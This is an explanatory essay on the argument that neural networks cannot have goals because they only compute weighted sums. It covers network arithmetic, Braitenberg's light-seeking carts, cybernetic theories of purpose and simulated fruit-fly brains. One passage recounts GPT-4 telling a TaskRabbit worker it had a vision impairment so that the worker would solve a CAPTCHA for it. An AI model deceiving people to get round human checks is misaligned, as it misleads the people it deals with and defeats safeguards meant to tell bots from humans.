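# The "Just Weighted Sums" Objection to Attributing Goals to Neural Networks

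## What the objection says and what a neural network computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. It multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each total, and repeats the process on the results. Large networks perform many billions of these operations to produce a single output. Such networks recognise faces, play board games and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers and journalists often describe what a network "wants" or "is trying to do". Others object that this description makes no sense because the network only multiplies and adds, and nothing that does only that can want anything.

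That answer is the "just weighted sums" objection to attributing goals to neural networks. A goal here is a state of affairs, and a system that has one behaves in a way organised to bring that state about. The dispute is over what else having a goal requires. Whether a network is conscious or understands anything is a separate question, and a person can doubt both while still thinking that it has goals.

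### How people put it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave one of the best-known versions of the objection in a June 2023 essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that AI is "math – code – computers, built by people", and called the idea that it will develop motives of its own a "superstitious handwave". AI "doesn't have goals", he wrote, "because it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The essay, a polemic against regulation, does not separate the argument about mathematics from the argument about life. The toaster illustrates only the second, since an ordinary toaster does no mathematics. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the…'*, Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

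Two months earlier the computer scientist Cal Newport had explained ChatGPT to readers of *The New Yorker*, writing that its brilliance owes less to a ghost in the machine than to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications". Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote the passage in *Going Whole Hog*, a philosophical defence of the view that language models think, as an example of what they call "Just an X" scepticism, which they regard as a fallacy. Newport concludes that ChatGPT is "more automaton than golem". He does not mention goals there, but people reason in the same way when they cite a network's mechanism as grounds for denying that it has goals. Cappelen and Dever also quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for whom language models are little more than "autocomplete on steroids". Marcus's phrase describes the network's task of continuing a text rather than the operations Newport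 describes.

In 2026, writers still deny that AI has goals, but often for reasons other than the "just weighted sums" objection. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* concludes that today's systems show "no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires", and relies on the idea that only a self-maintaining body could care about anything. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry holds that these systems want nothing "beyond what has been programmed into them", because they lack the evolutionary history that gave animals their drives. People can also describe the arithmetic without concluding anything about goals. In the talk *What is an LLM?* (2026), a computer scientist assured a Zen community that large language models involve no magic and are "just doing arithmetic, on a very large scale", which someone who firmly believes that machines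 have goals could accept.

### Neurons, layers and attention

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron. One with two inputs computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b a fixed number called the bias. The part inside the brackets is the weighted sum. The function f is the nonlinearity, and a very common choice for it replaces negative values by zero and leaves the rest alone. Take weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1. For inputs 3 and 1 the weighted sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If x₂ rises to 2, the sum falls to −1.5 and the neuron outputs 0.

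A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, each with its own weights. These weights form a matrix, W, with one row for each neuron. The layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is now the list of inputs, b is the list of biases, and f acts on each total separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. The outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, which is why people who know the field tend to say "it's just matrix multiplication" where others say "it's just maths".

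The nonlinearity looks like a detail, but without it the layers would be pointless. Suppose two layers compute weighted sums only. Then the output is

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the right-hand side is a single layer, with W₂W₁ as its matrix. Doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. A hundred such layers would likewise collapse into one.

A single weighted sum is also very rigid. Raising x₁ by one always changes the output by w₁, whatever the other inputs happen to be. It therefore cannot produce even the "exclusive or", an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and of 0 otherwise, because there raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must increase the output if x₂ is 0 and decrease it if x₂ is 1. Two neurons with the nonlinearity above, and a weighted sum of their outputs, are enough:

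y = f(x₁ + x₂) − 2f(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With both inputs at 1 this gives 2 − 2 = 0, and with only one of them at 1 it gives 1 − 0 = 1. What f adds, then, is that the effect of one input can depend on another. Any behaviour of the form "turn left if there is a wall ahead, otherwise go on" needs that. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a network with one intermediate layer, given enough neurons, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. The words "weighted sums and nonlinearities" thus describe what a network consists of and put hardly any limit on which outputs it can give for which inputs. (Whether training will find the right weights is another matter.)

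Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that adds an operation called attention. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, x. Three trained matrices turn each x into three further lists, the query q = W_Q x, the key k = W_K x and the value v = W_V x. To update token i, the network compares its query with the key of each token j that it may draw on (usually the earlier ones and itself):

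s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. The network then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the values:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

In the phrase "river bank", suppose the score of "bank" with "river" is 2 and its score with itself is 0. The exponentials are about 7.4 and 1, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the new list for "bank" comes mostly from "river". If "savings" replaces "river", the same trained matrices will generally give different scores, and therefore different weights.

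The last formula is a weighted sum whose weights are computed by the network for each text, not stored in the model. Strictly speaking, then, a transformer does more than multiply its inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply a simple function. Someone who raises the objection can easily accept this correction, since computing a weight is only more arithmetic.

After the last layer, the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Newport complains that ChatGPT "maintains no persistent state". The weights do stay the same throughout a conversation, but the growing text carries information from one step to the next, because each new token depends on the text so far, including what the network produced.

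### What training does, and what it leaves open

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out as random numbers, and a separate program adjusts them to improve a score, the training objective. For a language model in its main phase of training, the score measures how well it predicts the next token of existing text. If the network gives the correct token a probability p, the penalty is L = −log p, which is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. The training program works out how much the penalty would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

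w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Developers repeat this step over an enormous amount of text. Later, they often also train the network on rewards, raising the probability of outputs that people or automatic checks score highly.

In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung infers the network's goal directly from this procedure. Cheung is discussing the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%" and defines a want as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Cheung reasons that a model trained with a reward is built to be very good at getting it, and so wants the reward in Gowers's sense.

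Accepting the definition does not justify this step. The formula for the penalty or the reward is part of the training program, and the developers can delete it after training without changing how the network runs. The trained weights did well by that measure on the cases that came up, but different patterns of behaviour can do equally well on those cases. Suppose a cleaning robot's makers reward it for reaching its charger, which stands under the window in every training room. A network that steers to the charger and a network that steers to the window will earn the same reward, and they will behave differently only in a room where the charger is somewhere else. Gowers's own definition refers to aims that systems have as a result of their training, but it does not specify what those aims are.

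The same gap weakens an argument on the other side. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains systems by reward), denied in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models have goals. According to the summary in *Richard Sutton, Father of RL, Thinks LLMs Are a Dead End*, his reason is that predicting the next token does not change the outside world, so it cannot count as a substantive goal. Even if he is right about that, his point concerns the training objective and does not rule out other goals in the trained network. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) add in *Deflating Deflationism* that "next-token prediction" is an extremely general description. It covers arithmetic tasks such as continuing "2 + 2 =" and logic tasks such as finishing a syllogism about Socrates, without specifying what a network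 must do internally to get them right.

### The argument and its three versions

Written out in full, the objection is short:

1. Every operation in a neural network is a weighted sum or a nonlinearity.
2. Nothing made only of weighted sums and nonlinearities has goals.
3. Therefore no neural network has goals.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The description of the operations is correct once it includes attention, and hardly anyone disputes it. The objection therefore depends on the claim that nothing made only of such operations has goals. People seldom state this claim outright and usually imply it with the word "just". They could defend it with at least three different reasons, which are best considered separately because a reply to one may not answer the others.

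In the composition version, the objection is that a network has no goals because none of its operations has one. Multiplying, adding and replacing a negative number with zero are all aimless, and the objection holds that a trillion aimless operations are still aimless together. Inferences from parts to wholes are sometimes sound (a wall of red bricks is red) and sometimes commit the fallacy of composition (a wall of light bricks can be heavy). Defenders of this version have to explain why a lack of goals carries over from the parts to the whole, as the colour of the bricks does.

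The superfluity and exclusion versions adapt a distinction that Grzankowski and colleagues draw among arguments against attributing minds to language models. Some are meant to show that a mental state is not needed to explain what a model does, and others that something about the model rules the mental state out. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the distinction to beliefs, pain and understanding, but it also applies to goals.

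The superfluity version of the objection holds that the arithmetic already explains everything, so there is no need to mention goals. Given the weights and the input, a clerk with a calculator could eventually work out the probability of each possible next token without using the word "goal". Quanta Magazine's essay makes a similar argument about a real case, though it appeals to training data and likelihood instead of multiplications. Researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to hire a human through the errand service TaskRabbit to get around the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine points out that the internet is full of accounts of the trouble these puzzles give people with poor sight, which made the excuse a statistically likely thing to write. If that accounts for the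 reply, we don't need the natural explanation that GPT-4 aimed to deceive the worker in order to get the puzzle solved.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for an argument of this kind. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the explanation without the mental state must be better, for example because it assumes less. Cappelen and Dever describe a more careful version of the "Just an X" sceptic, who adds a premise to the same effect, that the low-level features fully explain all the system's functions. Even if all of this holds, the superfluity version removes only the reason to believe in the network's goals, because a hypothesis we don't need can still be true. To conclude that the network has no goals, one has to add the premise that we should deny whatever we don't need to assume.

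The exclusion version makes the stronger claim that a network could not have goals, because goals require something that arithmetic lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of an argument that a model cannot feel pain because its outputs come from "successive matrix multiplications", a disembodied process, and only embodied systems can feel pain. For goals, Andreessen says the missing ingredient is life, and Boudry says it is a history of natural selection. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, defends a milder, related view that AI agents do have purposes, but ones that others have imposed on them. However much the arithmetic explains, defenders of the exclusion version must say what the missing ingredient is, why goals need it and why a network cannot have it.

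### Two things "having a goal" can mean

The dispute also concerns what the objectors are denying. Shea distinguishes outcome-directed systems from goal-directed ones in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025) and in *Representation and Agency*, a short account of that paper from April 2026. A system is outcome-directed if it reliably produces a certain outcome, judged by its behaviour alone. It is goal-directed if it produces the outcome because an internal state represents that outcome and guides action towards it.

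The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates the behavioural notion with an example it credits to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to speak of its goals if someone filled it with oranges and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. The essay explicitly says that this would imply nothing in particular about the mechanism inside. Gowers's definition of a want is also behavioural.

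An example with two delivery robots shows what goal-directedness adds to outcome-directedness. Both robots end up in the kitchen wherever in the house they start. One rolls there because the floor slopes towards the kitchen. The other stores the kitchen's position, compares it with its own and chooses moves that reduce the difference. Both are outcome-directed in this house, but only the second is goal-directed. To check this, we can replace the stored position with the bathroom's. The second robot will then drive to the bathroom, while the first has no stored position to replace.

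The distinction interests Shea because it bears on coherence. On an approach inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we treat something as an agent when doing so makes sense of its behaviour. Behaviour-based approaches like this one guarantee coherence, because the pattern that justifies attributing a goal is already coherent. A system with internal representations could still lack coherence, since several of them might steer it towards different outcomes and lead it to undo with one action what it had just achieved with another. People face the same problem. In Shea's example, someone at a buffet wants to eat as much as possible but also to keep the good opinion of friends, and must trade these aims off in a fairly stable way to achieve either. Shea therefore argues that an account of agency based on internal representations should also require mechanisms that keep a system's goals from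 defeating each other, and treats this as a matter of degree.

Some apparent disagreements about AI goals shrink once the terms are defined. Gowers's estimate of a near-100% chance that AI has wants is a claim about behaviour. Boudry, who thinks AI wants "nothing much", accepts that digital systems have "goals" in the sense of narrow, programmed targets, but denies that they have the fixed drives and the impulse to self-preservation of an evolved creature. Both could be right, and neither claim settles whether a network can be goal-directed in Shea's sense, which depends on whether some state among its weighted sums represents an outcome and steers the system towards it.

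## A two-wheeled machine that steers towards a light

The composition version of the objection holds that a system made up of operations without goals cannot have a goal. A very small machine is enough to test this. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary carts, one of the simplest of which has two light sensors at the front, two motors at the back, and wires that make each motor run faster as more light falls on the sensor connected to it. Four weights fully describe how its sensors control its wheels.

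### Four weights and a lamp

Call the readings of the left and right sensors l and r. The speeds of the wheels are

left wheel = w₁l + w₂r

right wheel = w₃l + w₄r

so the cart is a single layer of two neurons with no bias. (The usual nonlinearity would change nothing here, because neither speed is negative.)

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the cart and to its left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. If the wires cross, w₂ and w₃ are 1 and the other two weights are 0, so the left wheel gets 0.5 and the right wheel 0.8. The right side then travels further, and the cart turns left, towards the lamp. If the wires run straight back instead, w₁ and w₄ are 1 and the others are 0, so the left wheel gets 0.8 and the right wheel 0.5, and the cart turns away. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a robotics chapter that explains the wiring in the same way, notes that Braitenberg attributed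 fear to the cart that turns away. He called the other cart's behaviour aggression, because it speeds up as it approaches the lamp and runs into it.

Each turn changes the sensor readings. After the crossed cart swings left, the lamp is more nearly in front of it, and the readings might be 0.75 on the left and 0.65 on the right. The left wheel then gets 0.65 and the right wheel gets 0.75, so the cart still turns left, but more gently. If it turns too far, the right reading becomes larger and the cart swings back. The uncrossed cart's first turn moves its right sensor further from the lamp. If its readings are now 0.8 and 0.4, the difference between its wheel speeds grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and it turns away more sharply. Once the lamp is behind it, both readings fall and it slows down in the darker part of the room.

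How fast the cart turns left depends on how much faster the right wheel runs than the left:

right wheel − left wheel = (w₃ − w₁)l + (w₄ − w₂)r

For the crossed cart this comes to l − r, and for the uncrossed cart to r − l. The operations are the same and only the sign differs. A cart can also steer towards a light without crossed wires. *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives*, a paper on robot navigation, sorts carts into four types, according to whether the wires cross and whether light speeds the motors up or slows them down. Two of the four head for the light: the crossed cart whose motors speed up and the uncrossed cart whose motors slow down. For example, with uncrossed weights of −1 and a bias of 1, the wheels get 0.2 and 0.5, and the cart turns towards the lamp and slows as it approaches.

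What a cart tends towards depends on both its weights and how its sensors and wheels connect to the world. If we plug each sensor into the other's socket, a cart with the crossed cart's weights will steer away from the lamp. If we hold the cart in the air, it will compute the same kind of sums without approaching anything. The cart multiplies and adds in all of these cases, so that fact cannot explain the difference between them.

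### Which properties carry over from parts to wholes

The crossed cart approaches lamps, but none of its parts does, whether a wire or the multiplication of 0.8 by 1. So a whole can tend towards an outcome even if none of its parts does. Arguing that the whole lacks this tendency because its parts lack it is the fallacy of composition.

Mass does carry over from the parts of the cart to the whole, as red does from bricks to a wall, because it doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. Swapping the wires makes the cart drive the other way but leaves its mass unchanged. Defenders of the composition version would have to show that goals are like mass in this respect, so that no rearrangement of aimless parts could produce one. One possible reason is that goals need a special ingredient that each part must contribute to, but that is a claim about what goals require, so it belongs to the exclusion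 version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that the objection commits this fallacy in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website of their book about the dangers of AI. Their example is a digital photograph, which a computer stores as ones and zeros but which can show flowers in natural light. It would be a mistake to expect the picture to be about something numerical. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that arithmetic can only be about arithmetic, but it is weaker than the cart as an argument about goals. A sceptic can say that the ones and zeros show flowers only to people who have agreed on a file format and look at the screen, whereas the crossed cart reaches the lamp with nobody in the room. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask why being made of mathematics should stop AIs from doing more when it did not stop them from playing chess or writing poetry, and where the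 sceptic would draw the line. This is a fair question, but it only shifts the burden of proof, because sums could do all these things without being able to have goals.

They add that an AI is, strictly speaking, a physical machine whose operations mathematics describes. The biologist Daniel McShea relied on a similar distinction in *Machine wanting* (2013), where he argued that wants are physical things and not propositions, so no machine of pure logic will ever want anything, and that what matters is a certain physical structure. A sceptic could use the first half of this argument to say that the cart's equations, worked out on paper, want nothing. That seems right, but it doesn't count against attributing a goal to the cart, which is a physical machine.

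### Purpose as feedback

A sceptic does better to accept all of this and deny that it concerns goals. The cart is outcome-directed, in Shea's term, because it reliably ends up at the lamp. But a marble released on the side of a bowl just as reliably ends up at the bottom, and hardly anyone thinks that the marble has a goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that a ball rolling downhill is not trying to do anything and that the impression that it is exists "only in the watcher's mind". He then considered Builder, a program that stacks blocks and rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down. Builder seems to want a tower, but once we know how it works, it no longer looks so different from the ball. A sceptic can say the same of Braitenberg's carts. Eddie Kohler, who wrote a simulator for them, takes Braitenberg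 to be showing that intelligence is observed rather than innate.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), forty-one years before *Vehicles*, that some machines differ from rolling balls. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that we may interpret as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They did not count every useful machine as purposeful. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards a final condition. People use guns for purposes, but can also fire them at random. They did count a torpedo that homes in on its target, because the purpose is intrinsic to how it performs.

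On their account, negative feedback makes the difference. At each moment, the torpedo's distance from its goal controls what it does next, in the direction that reduces the error. They called this kind of behaviour teleological, a word that had fallen into disrepute because people took it to mean that a future event causes a present one. Feedback doesn't require that, since the error that steers the torpedo exists now. One of their examples, a machine that steers by the light of a moving target, is almost exactly the crossed cart. If it overshoots badly, the stronger signal from the other side turns it back too far, and it swings more and more widely until it misses. They compared this with patients with a damaged cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

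Their classification also excludes the marble, though for a reason that has little to do with feedback. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. The cart runs on its own battery, while the marble moves only because someone lifted it and gravity pulls it down. But the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test for purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the soaring flight of a bird as an example of passive behaviour, which implies that a vulture has no purpose while it glides down to a carcass. Similarly, a cart whose sensors were solar cells that drove the motors directly would count as passive, even though it would steer just as the battery cart does.

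Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the whole scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He pointed out that its definition of behaviour covers even a static object with others moving around it, and that its definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation". The three never explain this word, which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a stone at the foot of a cliff is correlated with the cliff. Taylor also raised the harder problem of identifying which outcome is the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In a room with one lamp, the crossed cart touches the lamp, reaches the place where the light is brightest and makes its two readings equal, and any of these could be called its goal.

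Replying to Taylor's objections to their paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* what important difference it would make to our analysis of a car chasing a man down a road if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. It might make no important difference to predicting where the car goes. But we know what the driver is after partly because drivers can tell us, and we have no such reports from the cart.

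### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers tried to describe the behaviour more exactly. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, drew on the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff for two marks of a goal-directed system. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to find a course from many starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both into numbers. Persistence is

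P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R the share that would do so by chance. Random movement scores 0 and a system that never moves away scores 1. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a line through the origin and take Q = 1/slope. A system that always travels twice as far as it needs to scores 0.5.

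Lee and McShea tried the measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical and on a person using one finger to find a hidden source of heat under a metal plate. In a typical stretch of the channel, 14,510 of the bacteria's 27,803 moves went the right way. That is 52.2%, against the 50% expected by chance, which gives a persistence of about 0.04. The person's persistence was mostly between 0.08 and 0.47. The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, at about 0.71 or 0.50 depending on where the researchers drew the finish line, compared with 0.18 for the person. Lee and McShea draw little from the comparison because the two tasks were so different.

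The cart does well on both measures. It turns back to the lamp when nudged, and it can start from almost anywhere in the room. But a marble in a bowl of syrup also does well. It creeps straight to the bottom without overshooting, so every move brings it closer and its path is as short as the bowl allows. That gives P = 1 and Q = 1, better than the person or the bacteria. (In a dry glass bowl, the marble swings back and forth through the bottom and moves away almost as often as towards it, so its persistence is barely above 0, though it comes to rest in the same place.) The equations don't distinguish the marble from the cart either. Near the bottom, the marble in syrup moves at a rate proportional to its displacement, dx/dt = −kx. If θ is the small angle between the cart's heading and the lamp, and we ignore the cart's forward motion, its steering obeys an equation of the same form, dθ/dt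 = −kθ.

Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth, and they have responded to it in opposite ways. Nagel excluded the ball in a bowl because it has no internal parts that respond to one another. The cart meets that standard, but only barely. A change in the light alters a sensor's output, which alters a motor's speed, which turns the cart and so changes the readings of both sensors. The cart differs from the ball because we can reverse its tendency by swapping two wires inside it, without changing the room. To send the ball somewhere else, we would have to reshape the bowl.

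McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count things like the marble as goal-directed. They think that a goal-directed thing is always a smaller entity guided by a larger field around it, and that how goal-directed it is depends on how many such levels are nested inside it and how many run in parallel. The ball in its gravitational field has a single level, while a bacterium is a little more goal-directed and a dung beetle much more. In *Elusive but everywhere*, an essay for a general audience, they accept that even a falling rock is goal-directed, though "minimally, negligibly". On this view, the marble is no objection to attributing a goal to the cart. But the attribution then claims so little that a sceptic could accept it without conceding much.

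The measures also do not solve Taylor's problem, since nobody can count moves towards the goal without first deciding what the goal is. McShea and Babcock conclude that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind deflects it. If we named the ground as its goal instead, the ball would count as persistent. Lee and McShea say that we cannot use their numbers to decide whether a system is goal-directed. Nagel, in a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, recalling that people once regarded the rise of smoke as goal-directed. Newer behavioural measures for AI agents have similar difficulties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that a leading one gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others.

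Stricter conditions would exclude the cart as well as the marble. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require a system to begin an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances along the way, and finish by registering success, persisting or giving up coherently. The crossed cart only compensates for disturbances. It starts when light reaches it and keeps pushing after it hits the lamp. Tests from animal psychology, which check whether an action depends on the value of its result, are stricter still.

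When the lamp is switched off, both readings drop to zero and the cart stops. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to feedback accounts by pointing out that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which send out no signals to steer by. The cart could not search for something that sends out no signal, because it has no internal state that stands for being at the lamp. It is more like the delivery robot that rolls down a sloping floor than the one that stores the kitchen's position. The sceptic is therefore right that the cart is not goal-directed in Shea's sense.

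The cart can't steer towards the lamp once the light goes out because it has no memory of where the lamp is, but arithmetic can supply one. A neuron that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 1, and receives no other input, keeps its value indefinitely. Two such neurons could store the lamp's position after the light went out, and the cart could steer by them using a few more weighted sums and nonlinearities.

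## A fruit fly's brain described as weighted sums

People have goals if anything does, and they have them thanks to brains whose cells pass electrical signals to one another. According to the parity reply, if those cells do little more than add up weighted inputs, the "just weighted sums" objection would rule out goals in people as well as in machines, which is a good reason to think that something is wrong with it. *Aren't AIs "just math"?* gives a popular version of this reply, which compares calling an AI "just math" with calling a human "just biochemistry". It also uses the example of a tiger, which is dangerous even though it is made of atoms and chemical reactions. A sceptic can answer that chemistry isn't arithmetic, so the parity reply is stronger if brains, like neural networks, can be described as weighted sums.

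In 1943, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described idealised nerve cells that fire when enough of their inputs are active, and showed that networks of such cells can carry out logical operations. Artificial neural networks descend partly from this work, as the review *Deep learning for computational biology* notes. For a long time nobody could check how much of an animal's behaviour such a description captures, because nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any brain much larger than a worm's.

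### A simulation with one adjustable number

Researchers now have such a diagram for the adult fruit fly. They stained a fly's brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and used a computer to trace every cell from slice to slice. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that correcting the computer's tracing by hand took 33 person-years. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the result as a matrix with one row and one column for each of about 139,000 neurons. Each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons, and most entries are 0 because most pairs of neurons do not touch. The matrix is the same kind of object as the W of an artificial layer.

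Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly earlier version of the diagram, with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal), into a running simulation. The weight from neuron j to neuron i is

w_ji = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus sign if j excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g. When neuron j fires, w_ji is added to the input of neuron i after a short delay. Between these events the two quantities follow

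20 · dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 · dg/dt = −g

where time is in milliseconds. The input fades within a few milliseconds and the voltage drifts back to rest, but if the voltage passes −45 the neuron fires and resets.

By these equations, a resting neuron fires if the excitatory synapses acting on it at the same moment outnumber the inhibitory ones by at least about 162. With 200 excitatory and 30 inhibitory synapses, the sum is 170 and the neuron fires, but 30 more inhibitory synapses would lower the sum to 140 and prevent it from firing. This is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, except that recent inputs also count a little.

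Shiu and colleagues did not train the network. They took all the numbers from the diagram and earlier measurements except the 0.275, which they chose so that sugar would activate the feeding neuron MN9 about as strongly as it should. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the weights at random among the connections, it fired in 1 run out of 100.

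The researchers then compared the simulation with living flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the simulation, and eight of them activated MN9. For a broader test, the researchers bred flies in which light switches on a chosen type of neuron, and tried 106 types. In the simulation, 11 of these types could activate MN9, and 10 of the 11 made living flies lift the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types that could not activate MN9 in the simulation.

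The most striking predictions contradicted what researchers would have expected. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to weak salt, but they suppressed MN9 in the simulation, and activating them in real flies suppressed feeding on weak sugar. For grooming, the researchers compared two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, with 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The second group barely activated the cell in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed this. This is probably because the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. When Shiu and colleagues silenced these three neurons in the simulation, the cell responded, but they have not tried this in a fly.

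Of the 164 predictions tested, 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates the simulation's accuracy, because most of the 106 neuron types have no effect on the proboscis, and someone who answered "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of them. Without the experiment on those types, the figure is 84%, which is still remarkable for a simulation in which every neuron follows the same two equations.

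### A trained network with a fly's wiring

A defender of the objection might point out that a simulation in which neurons fire and reset still differs from the networks behind chatbots. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network more similar to those. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections copied from the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Its nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero. They left 734 numbers open, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse between two types is. They set these as developers do with artificial networks, by training the network on a task, which was to estimate how things in video clips were moving.

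The researchers did not train the network on recordings from neurons, so they could compare it with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases, and experimenters had established the preference of 32 types. The network that did best at the task matched 30 of these, and the median across a group of trained networks matched all 32. The networks also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to movement in particular directions. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the preferences for light and dark mostly remained, but the sensitivity to direction did not. Training without the detailed wiring also worked poorly.

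This shows that one network can be both a fair model of part of a brain and an ordinary trained network. It doesn't show that a fly learns to see by the same procedure, since the fly is born with most of this wiring. Neuroscientists are used to the overlap between brain models and trained networks. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* calls a region that flies use for navigation "a tractable deep recurrent neural network".

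### Simulated flies that look for food

A simulated brain can be used to predict which neurons respond to sugar, but it needs a body and something to look for before it can do anything that looks like pursuing a goal. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems attached Shiu's model to a virtual fly, which walked to a slice of virtual banana, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few of the brain's output neurons set the fly's speed and direction, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved its legs. The simulated vision hardly affected its behavior.

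Other neuroscientists quickly objected to the company calling this an "uploaded" fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had connected the simulated nervous system of a worm to a fly's body and, with enough training of the link between them, made the body walk like a fly. A simulated fly's walking is therefore poor evidence that its brain's wiring produces the behavior. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, partly agreed and said that the fly was not a full copy. The same problem affects most of the fly brains that people posted online in September 2026, when simulated flies played computer games. One of these was trained so heavily on a single track of the game Beat Saber that it hardly used its visual input, and according to Mineault, most such demonstrations lack a full loop from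 sensing to moving.

In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a stricter experiment in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, using Shiu's equations and no training. They put the network in a virtual body and released it in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls. On average it reached 95% of them. When they rewired the network at random, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached 18%. They also disconnected the senses and replayed the intact fly's leg movements from a slightly different starting direction, and the fly reached 2% of the sources in each arena. So the network was steering by feedback, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had taken as the mark of purpose in machines.

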